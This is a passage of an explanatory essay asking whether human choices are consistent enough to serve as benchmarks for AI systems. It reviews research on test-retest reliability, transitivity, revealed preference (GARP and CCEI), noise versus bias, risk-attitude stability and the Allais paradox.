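# Is human behaviour coherent enough to serve as a benchmark for AI systems?

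## What do coherence and a human benchmark mean?

A human benchmark is a measurement of people that researchers use to judge an AI system. It may be an exam score that the system has to match, a set of human answers treated as correct, or a record of how people choose when money or safety is at stake. Each kind assumes that human behaviour is consistent enough to serve as a standard. Over some seventy years, psychologists and behavioural economists have gathered evidence that people often contradict themselves and one another, which casts doubt on the use of human benchmarks. How much doubt depends on what researchers use the human data for.

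Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, questioned 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. They were testing whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, could imitate particular individuals, and wanted to know how consistently those individuals answered the same questions. Participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Their personality scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

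The participants also played five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Across the games, the average gap between a person's first choice and their choice a fortnight later was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28, so using a person's own earlier choice reduced the error by only a quarter. For personality, the equivalent errors were 0.30 and 0.65 on a five-point scale, a reduction of more than half. Park and colleagues list several possible causes of this instability, including measurement error, uncertain respondents and real change over the fortnight. Whatever the causes, these people's personality scores would make a good fixed human reference, unlike their individual choices about money.

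### Four uses of people as a benchmark

A human benchmark can be a score to beat, a source of correct answers, a pattern to reproduce or a standard of conduct. Writers on AI readily switch between these meanings, but each depends on different features of human behaviour.

The most familiar kind of human benchmark is a score to beat. Researchers give people and an AI system the same test under a stated procedure, and the people's score is the human baseline. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose such a procedure for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's result is the percentage of those people it outperforms. This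 kind of benchmark doesn't require individuals to be consistent. Someone may solve a puzzle on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, as long as the distribution of scores across the sample is much the same on both days.

Somebody else must be able to repeat the procedure. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. Reports often omit details of how the human baseline was measured. In an audit for *HumanVQA* (2026), 49 of 101 benchmark reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The term "human" also needs to be defined. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI agents, two people attempted each task and could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline measures people plus software.

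An answer key, the set of responses that counts as correct, is more demanding. *HUME* (2025) illustrates the contrast with search engines. In the TREC evaluations, human judgements of which documents are relevant define the right answer, and nobody scores the humans. People can supply an answer key only if they agree well enough to yield an answer and that answer is right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine published tests, most of them about social and moral understanding, and put them to a pool of 117 people. Participants matched the official answers 88% of the time on a set of simple ethical questions, but only 45% of the time on a set about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, where random guessing would give 50%. The key for that set lists the sentence "There's nothing wrong with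 the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Either the key or the participants are wrong about that sentence, or it has no single right answer. In any of these cases, developers would learn very little from a model's failure on it.

Ying and colleagues also separate "human-level" performance, which is measured by score, from "human-like" behaviour, which includes making the same mistakes and showing the same spread of opinion. Human-like behaviour is the aim with digital twins, which are language models that read a survey respondent's earlier answers and then stand in for that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) treats people as the "pragmatic gold standard" for such twins. This standard can look odd, because a better choice can count as a failure. If a red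 card comes up at random seven times in ten, guessing red every time wins 70% of rounds. Guessing red seven times in ten and black otherwise wins only 58%, yet many people guess in roughly that way. In a task of this kind, about 30% of people chose the better strategy. Every model chose it, so in this respect every model failed to imitate people.

A pattern of mistakes can be copied only if it is regular, which is why Park and colleagues tested their participants twice. The retest is a useful comparison, but a forecaster can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. As in the card example, someone who answers "yes" at random 70% of the time will match their own earlier answer 58% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time.

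When human behaviour serves as a standard of conduct, it determines how an AI system should act, or how well it must act before anyone relies on it. For example, a court might require a bail algorithm to do at least as well as judges. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, argues that algorithms are likely to be more accurate than people across a wide range of settings, because judges deciding on bail and doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks are systematically biased as well as inconsistent. Consistency alone would not make human behaviour a suitable standard, since a court could treat like cases alike and still be unjust in all of them.

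### Coherence, repetition and agreement

Coherence is the degree to which one agent's choices or judgements fit together, so that a single set of preferences or beliefs could explain them. Everyday speech uses the word "consistent" for this and for two other things as well:

- Giving the same answer twice: a critic awards a film four stars in March and, having forgotten the review, four stars again in June.
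- Obeying the rules of rational choice: a diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta also prefers soup to pasta.
- Agreeing with other people: two teachers, marking separately, give an essay the same grade.

Researchers use test-retest reliability to measure what the critic does. It is how closely two measurements of the same people, taken at different times, agree. A simpler version is self-agreement, the share of questions a person answers the same way on two occasions. The 79.5% from the General Social Survey questions is a self-agreement figure.

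The diner obeys transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that this rule makes it possible to give each option a number *u* such that the agent prefers A to B whenever *u*(A) > *u*(B). If preferences run in a circle, no such numbers exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length could mean, and Davidson thought the same of "preferred to". That should worry anyone who hopes to score an AI system by how far it satisfies somebody's preferences. For purchases, economists test whether such numbers could exist with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and measure how close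 the purchases come to passing with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

Invariance is the rule that a choice should not change when the same options are described or elicited differently. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first, 84% took the sure gain; in the second, 87% gambled; and 73% did both. Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When the experimenters showed people the combined options, everyone chose the better one.

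These respondents agreed closely with one another, and the same pattern appeared in a smaller version with real money. Their responses were still incoherent, which a check for only repetition or agreement would have missed.

The other two kinds of consistency can just as easily occur separately, since a person's judgements can be stable over time but differ from other people's. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge the similarity of pairs of AI-written answers on five-point scales, and showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average. Different raters agreed only moderately on similarity in meaning, with a correlation of 0.445. Ying and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the photograph known as The Dress, in which different viewers confidently see different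 colours.

Self-agreement also varies with the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each, then repeated the task months later. In every myth, the reader placed the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. One reader is weak evidence about readers in general, but this shows that a person can be consistent about one aspect of a text and not another. A changed answer also doesn't have to break any rule of choice. Someone who drank coffee last year and drinks tea now may have had coherent preferences throughout.

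### Noise and bias

How much human error harms a benchmark depends on whether it is bias, which is error in a consistent direction, or noise, which is unpatterned variation. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare them to shots at a target. A rifle with a bent sight puts every shot in the same wrong place, while poor marksmen scatter theirs around the bull's-eye. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of asking several people how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. They will all guess too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. Their guesses will also differ, and that spread is the noise.

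Statisticians can split total error exactly into bias and noise. Averaging over more independent answers reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, so the average of a thousand optimistic guesses about the kitchen is very precise but still optimistic.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see how widely the shots scatter but not whether they are off centre. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues point out that one can measure how far doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what is wrong with the patient. But even when people agree closely with each other and with their own earlier judgments, they may all be making the same mistake.

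In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony defines noise as "unwanted" variability in professional judgements. Different diagnoses from two doctors fit this definition because the doctors cannot both be right, but diners can order different dishes and all be well served. A judge who always sentences harshly is harder to classify, because the harshness is a bias in that judge's own record but adds to the variability across the court. Averaging over many judges will dilute the harshness, but asking the same judge again won't help because the bias will recur.

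### What people do and what they ought to do

A descriptive standard is an account of how people choose, and a normative standard is an account of how they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) treats the two as parallel enterprises. Tversky and Kahneman argue that no single theory can provide both, because any normative theory must include invariance, the rule that preferences should not depend on how the options are described, and people's actual choices violate it. They also set out the reasons economists have had to hope that the two would coincide: people pursue their goals fairly well when they have incentives and a chance to learn, competition weeds out those who do not, and the rules of rational choice are so appealing that one would expect people to follow them.

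A human benchmark can be used as a description of what people do or as a guide to what they should do. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked 2,058 Americans whether they would accept a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% refused, compared with 4% of the digital twins built from the same people's other answers. The twins describe these Americans poorly, but their answers are better guidance for someone who expects to catch the flu. Whether the twins did well therefore depends on which use is intended, and more data about the 2,058 people will not settle that.

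Philosophers also disagree about how far normative standards should be relaxed to allow for human limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes one response on which cognitive limits are irrelevant to what agents ought to do, and another that tries to take them into account, sometimes on the principle that "ought implies can".

### What has to stay put

Any benchmark needs a quantity that stays the same when someone repeats the stated procedure. Does that require each person to be coherent, or even to give the same answer twice?

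The *Twin-2K-500* data give some reason to think not. The same people answered the vaccine question and 16 other sets of questions a second time, at least two weeks later. On average their answers matched at 81.72%, on a measure where random guessing gets 59.17%, so individuals' answers changed a good deal. The share refusing the vaccine was 45.10% the first time and 44.80% the second, a net change of about six people, but others may have switched in opposite directions and cancelled out. The group's demand for 40 products at various prices was also nearly identical both times.

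A group can therefore be steady even if its members are not, and it can also be incoherent when every member is coherent. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) states the transitivity rule for "a person, group, or society", but a society that decides by majority vote can break it. If one voter ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

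Stable group results may be enough when the benchmark is a score for AI systems to beat. They are of little use when a system needs to match one person's preferences. An AI assistant choosing a flat for a client gets no help from knowing that 45% of Americans reliably answer a question in a certain way. It has to work from the client's own preferences, and if the client ranks the flats differently when the advertisements are reworded, there may be no fixed ranking to find.

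## How consistent are people's choices?

People who choose twice between the same two gambles often choose differently the second time. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) cites more than 70 years of studies in which this happened, including experiments by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951) and by John Hey and Chris Orme (1994).

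In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, 155 people chose between 47 pairs of gambles, with outcomes ranging from losing £1 to winning £5, and saw each pair four times. A computer then picked one of each person's decisions and played the chosen gamble for real money. On average, two choices by the same person between the same pair of gambles matched 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. In 2001, Hey found a rate of 89.8% with a larger set of similar gambles, but compared only consecutive rounds. Spicer and colleagues found that choices matched less often when the repetitions were further apart.

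If about a fifth of people's choices change on repetition, only about a tenth of their choices may be mistakes. Suppose someone prefers gamble A to gamble B but picks B by accident one time in ten. Two of this person's choices will match if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they will match 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time.

Spicer and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had caused some of the inconsistency by shuffling the questions. A prize of £3 may look large after a run of £1 prizes and small after a run of £5 ones. So they put half of the repetitions in the same order as before, but this made no difference to how often people changed their choices. People grew more consistent with each round of practice, but they were no more likely to choose the gambles with the higher average payout. They seemed to be settling into simple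 rules of thumb. Training people until their answers stopped changing would therefore give a more consistent human baseline, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their choices.

### Switching with full knowledge

Many people change their answers even when they know a question is being repeated, so these changes are not only due to forgetting earlier answers among dozens of similar questions. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries, each repeated three times with other questions in between. Later in the session, they told the students that they would see each question three times in a row, and then asked seven of the ten again in that way. In the first part, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one repeated question, and in the second part 71% did.

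Those percentages count anybody who switched even once. In the first part, students gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases, and nearly all the switching was on four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva designed to be hard. One of these questions offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 32, 45 or 56. (Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.) Between 39% and 51% of students switched on each hard question. On questions with an obviously better option, such as a guaranteed 85 tokens against a three-in-four chance of 16 or less, no more than 6% did.

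People still switched their answers when the prizes were larger. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology faced a hard choice between gambles three times in a row for ten times the money, half of them switched. People also switched on choices that didn't involve gambles. When another group chose between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, 34% gave different answers within three consecutive attempts. In a choice between an equal division of money among three people and a larger but very unequal one, 42% switched.

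### Slips, near-ties and deliberate mixing

On easy questions, the students almost never chose one lottery and then the other a few seconds later. This suggests that the simplest explanation for switching, a slip such as clicking on the wrong option, doesn't account for most of it, because slips should be about as common on easy questions as on hard ones.

Errors of judgement are more plausible, because they should be most common when two options are close in value. In the usual model, a person picks *x* over *y* when *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + *ε* > 0, where *u* is the value of each option to that person and *ε* is a random disturbance, drawn afresh each time. If the disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a person whose preferences never change will repeat an earlier choice 50% of the time when the two options are equally good, 73% when one is better by 1, and 96% when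 it is better by 2.

Agranov and Ortoleva doubted this account because, once they had controlled for whether a question was hard, the gap in value between its two lotteries did little to predict who would switch. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out that a statistical model could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of the value gap in these data, because the lotteries' average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens on the hard questions and by at least 15 on the easy ones.

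Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, and showed them each pair four times. In 30 of the pairs, the difference in value was intermediate. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from a separate set of questions, so they did not use the same choices to make and test their predictions. All but three students changed their choice on at least one pair, and students did so more often when the two lotteries were closer in value to them.

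The third explanation is that people mix their choices deliberately. A student who chooses A twice and B once, knowing that only one decision will count, has in effect chosen a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of risky choice, gives no reason to prefer this, because the mixture's value is an average of the values of A and B and so cannot exceed the better of them. Mixing can make sense, though, for someone who is unsure how to value money and wants to be safe on every valuation. If A is worth $5 on one valuation and $1 on another, and B is the reverse, each is worth only $1 at worst, while a mixture of the two is worth more than $1 on both valuations.

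The students' own accounts support this. Of those who had switched during the consecutive repetitions, 79% said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try." Their response times also support it. On hard questions they typically took seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over the second and third, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they were probably not thinking the question through again. In addition, 29% of students chose at least once to pay a token for a computer to toss a coin for them.

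Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix their choices when the opportunity is obvious, but add that announcing the repetitions may have led students to think the experimenters wanted varied answers. They dispute that mixing explains ordinary inconsistency. In their first experiment, students also chose how likely they would like each lottery to be, in steps of a quarter, which are the mixtures that four repeated choices can produce. If the students had been switching to get a mixture they wanted, these probabilities should have matched how often they chose each lottery, but they did not. When offered a coin toss that cost money, the 221 participants in a later experiment took it only 4.5% of the time.

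Near-ties therefore seem to be the main reason people change their answers in an ordinary retest, where they don't know that a question will be repeated. This makes low self-agreement less worrying. A person who wavers between two nearly equal options loses little by picking either, and a person who deliberately varies their answers may have coherent preferences about mixtures of the options. An AI system that had to match one particular answer from either person would be matching a choice made partly by chance.

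### Attitudes to risk over the years

To learn whether a cautious person stays cautious, researchers need to measure the same people again months or years later, not just repeat gambles within an hour. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 different measures of how willing people are to take risks. For some measures, people describe their attitude, such as whether they are generally willing to take risks. For others, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. In behavioural tasks, they take a risk on the spot, by choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

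Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of three types of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It was 0.61 for self-described attitudes, 0.60 for reported frequency and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability for reported frequency varied widely by activity, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Behavioural tasks were less reliable than even measures of moods and emotions.

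This far larger body of data shows the same pattern as Park and colleagues' two-week retest, in which personality scores held steady and choices in money games did not. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that self-reports are more stable partly because someone answering a general question about risk can draw on a lifetime of episodes, whereas a task samples a few minutes of behaviour. Performance on a task may also depend on how well the person handles numbers.

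Reliability measures how consistently a test distinguishes between people, so it can be low either because individuals answer erratically or because they all answer much alike. Most people make the same choice in Tversky and Kahneman's question involving a sure $240, for example, so that question does little to separate cautious people from bold ones. A reliability of 0.25 therefore does not mean that three-quarters of people change their minds.

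The different measures also correlate only weakly with one another. The average correlation between any two was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or lower. Random error must account for some of this, because two noisy measurements can't correlate strongly even if they concern the same trait. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a self-described attitude and a behavioural task, that is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, and the actual correlations are far lower. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, while agreement depended a good deal on whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life.

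Anyone who wants an AI system to take the same risks its user would take must therefore decide which measure of the user's attitude to risk to trust. A questionnaire would give more repeatable results, but it may not predict what the user does when money is at stake.

### Testing whether purchases fit together

Repeating a question can reveal only one kind of inconsistency. A shopper's purchases may conflict with one another even if the shopper never faces the same prices twice. Economists look for such conflicts with GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

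A shopper makes two trips, each with 10 to spend on apples and bread. On the first trip, an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each trip.

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves |
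|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On the first trip, the shopper could have bought the apple-heavy basket for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more food. If more food is better, choosing the bread-heavy basket shows that the shopper strictly preferred it. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows a strict preference for the apple-heavy basket, so no single set of preferences can produce both purchases.

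GARP extends this reasoning to chains. If someone buys A when B costs no more, A is "directly revealed preferred" to B. If B is in turn directly revealed preferred to C, then A is revealed preferred to C, even if the person never had to choose between A and C. The purchases violate GARP if A is revealed preferred to B, by a chain of any length, and the person also bought B when A was cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the purchases maximise some utility function.

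Over enough purchases, almost everyone makes some inconsistent choices, so economists also measure how serious the inconsistencies are. To calculate the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they shrink the shopper's budgets until the inconsistencies disappear. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, they count a purchase as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another basket only if the other basket would have cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no inconsistencies remain.

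For this shopper, setting *e* at 0.9 shrinks the budget from 10 to 9. The rejected basket cost 8 on each trip, so the conflict remains. At 0.8 the budget is 8, and the rejected basket just fits. Neither purchase shows a strict preference, so the conflict disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. If the rejected basket had cost 9.90 on each trip, the shopper would still have violated GARP, but the CCEI would have been 0.99.

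A high score does not guarantee good judgement, because GARP tests only whether the choices could serve some consistent goal, not whether that goal is sensible. Someone who ignores prices and always buys equal amounts of two goods will score 1, and so will someone who always spends everything on the first good.

### Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this test to 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online. In each one, they divided a budget of points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, with equal chances. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from decision to decision, like the prices of apples and bread. At the end, the computer paid each person for one decision, at €0.25 per point.

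The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove participants' violations. According to slides by Silverman (2015), one of Choi's co-authors, the median was 0.930. A quarter of participants scored 0.998 or more, close to the perfect score of 1, while another quarter scored below 0.808, including a tenth who scored below 0.676. The shopper with the apples and bread would be in the bottom quarter.

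*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compares a language model with people on budget decisions, reports that 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP over 25 random budgets. More than half of the Dutch participants also violated it, so the size of the score is more informative than a pass or a fail. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese shoppers, who made 22 decisions, and report in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) that only 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9. Most of the Dutch participants scored above 0.9, which suggests that they were not choosing at random, although some of those with the lowest scores may have been choosing almost haphazardly.

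Comparisons between experiments can only be rough, because the score depends on which budgets people face. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) describes pairs of budget sets on which random choosers do equally well, but a person who alternates between two sets of preferences gets different scores. Scores from two tests are therefore not necessarily comparable just because random choosers do equally well on both. Comparisons between people and an AI system on this index should use the same budgets for both.

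Choi and colleagues also compared each household's wealth with the CCEI score of the member who handled its finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after they adjusted for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. The link hardly changed when they also adjusted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

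This is good evidence that the score reflects more than careless use of a mouse. How much more is hard to say, because the estimate in the main analysis of 517 households was 18%, with a margin of error from about 3% to over 30%. The study also can't show that consistency makes people wealthier. Some trait that the panel didn't measure could produce both, or managing a large sum of money could give people practice at this kind of decision.

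### The same people in the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who choose consistently in one setting should also do so in others. In the Dutch data, 624 participants had also taken part in a separate experiment on risk, which other economists had used to estimate how often each person chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.178, which already gave some reason to doubt that the ability is general.

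Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test using records from a supermarket chain in southern China. They identified customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. From each month's purchases they calculated average prices for meat and vegetables and the customer's total spending, which gave them 24 budget decisions per person. Then 1,055 of these customers came to a nearby store and made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch experiment, for real money.

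The average CCEI was 0.946 for the groceries and 0.941 for the experiment. But customers' scores in the supermarket were not correlated with their scores in the experiment, and three other measures of how badly choices violate GARP gave the same result.

The similar averages are also a little misleading. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among that person's own budgets and compared the scores of the shuffled choices with those of the real ones. In the experiment, 77% of people scored higher than at least 95% of their shuffles, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. A shopper who spends roughly the same share on meat every month will get a high score whatever the prices are, and shuffling the months will barely change it.

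Poor measurement could partly explain the missing correlation. The monthly average price for "meat" is not a price that any customer saw on a shelf. Tastes may also change with the seasons. Customers' preferences between meat and vegetables were different in spring than in autumn and winter, and GARP treats such a change as a contradiction. The supermarket scores were also unstable. Scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another pair, so they could hardly correlate strongly with anything else. However, when Chen and colleagues measured consistency by how closely purchases fitted a particular type of utility function, the supermarket scores were considerably steadier over time but still did not correlate with those from the experiment.

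Consistency did carry over between tasks that looked alike. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, all on similar screens. Their scores on these tasks correlated at between 0.25 and 0.41. These correlations may reflect a shared ability or only a shared habit, since people who picked middle options in the first task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the second. In the supermarket, the customers who shopped most often were the most consistent, but scores on a short intelligence test made no difference. The Dutch and Chinese results are therefore compatible, because skill with unfamiliar financial problems could help a household build wealth without making its grocery shopping more consistent.

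### Groups and individuals

As with the *Twin-2K-500* answers, the group results in these studies are a much better basis for a benchmark than the individual ones. In the Dutch panel, people over 65 scored about 5 points lower out of 100 than people under 35, and highly educated people scored nearly 3 points higher than those with little education. But such characteristics do little to predict one person's score. Age, sex, education, income, occupation and household type together accounted for only about 7% of the differences between participants' scores.

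A consistency test is also a doubtful way to choose whose judgements an AI system should follow. A developer might recruit only people with a CCEI above 0.95 to rate a chatbot's answers, but the supermarket study gives little reason to expect them to be unusually consistent at rating answers, which is very different from dividing points between accounts.

How consistently a person chooses depends largely on how close the options are. When one lottery was clearly better, almost all the students gave the same answer every time, so observing such a choice once would be a fair guide to what they wanted. On the hard questions, nearly half of them gave more than one answer. People are also most likely to want an assistant's help with these choices, where their past behaviour is the least useful guide to what they want.

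## Are the classic inconsistencies real or the product of noise?

People can waver between two nearly equal gambles without breaking any rule of rational choice. But psychologists and economists have also found more troubling patterns, in which many people contradict themselves in the same direction. The best known are choices that run in a circle, the Allais paradox, choices that change with the wording, and preferences that reverse when people name a price instead of choosing. Averaging more answers will not remove these patterns if they are real. But if they are mostly the result of wavering, better measurement should reveal coherent preferences against which an AI system could be judged.

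### Choices that run in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to make people violate transitivity, using five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the bigger difference between a and e and choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. An employer's preferences could form a similar cycle if they hired the applicant with the higher IQ score when two scores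 differed by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one.

After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight whose answers suggested that they might choose like this. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed at least one cycle, and Tversky judged the violations statistically significant for five of them. One student described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences obeyed it.

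### A transitive explanation

*Transitivity of preferences*, by the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, argues that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when their preferences never do. In their example, a student repeatedly asks an adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. The adviser always picks the nearer one, but teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the places are alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Over the term, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Three voters with these three rankings would produce the same cycle of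 majorities.

The psychologists therefore tested a model in which a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking may change from one moment to the next. This still limits what the person can do. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z, so for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15 and breaks the limit. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample. Across all the student's choices, departures this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if every ranking were transitive. Only one of the eight students broke the limits by a statistically significant margin.

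The psychologists checked 107 sets of pooled answers from other studies and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. One student broke the limits significantly with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes.

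This shows that transitive preferences could have produced most of the data, but not that they did. The model lets a person switch among any number of rankings in any proportions. The adviser had a reason to switch, but nobody has identified one for Tversky's students, and the student who described a rule gave one that produces circular preferences.

*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) tested a model based on that kind of rule, in which people compare prize with prize and chance with chance instead of valuing each gamble separately. The model was fitted to Tversky's data and to six replications. For about a third of participants, the best-fitting version correctly predicted circular majorities. A transitive model also fitted well for about a third of those participants, which leaves strong evidence of circular preferences for roughly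 one participant in five overall. Two of the older replications reported full data for only some of their participants. The two largest reported full data for everyone, and earlier analyses of them had found strong evidence against transitivity for six of 29 people and seven of 30.

To separate preferences from noise, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used both how often people chose each option and how long they took to choose. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two datasets were genuine, because no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

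Some people's preferences do seem to be circular, but these experiments used gambles designed to reveal this. When Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, and only six did when the differences in the chance of winning were twice as large. Most people's choices in such experiments are compatible with transitive preferences, so these results don't rule out ranking options by what a typical person prefers.

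### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem with two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

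Together, these choices violate independence, the rule that adding the same outcome, with the same probability, to both options should not change which one a person prefers. In the first part, both options include an 89% chance of $1 million. In the second, both include an 89% chance of nothing. Without those shared portions, the two parts are identical. In expected utility theory, where *u* is the value a person places on each outcome (in millions), taking the certain million means that

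0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0),

and the usual choice in the second part means that

0.11*u*(1) < 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

No values of *u* can satisfy both.

Simple noise does not explain this well. In expected utility theory, the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both parts, so equal noise would produce the same split of choices each time. If the second part is harder to judge, extra noise would bring a person's choices closer to 50:50, but it would not make someone who usually chooses the safer option usually choose the riskier one.

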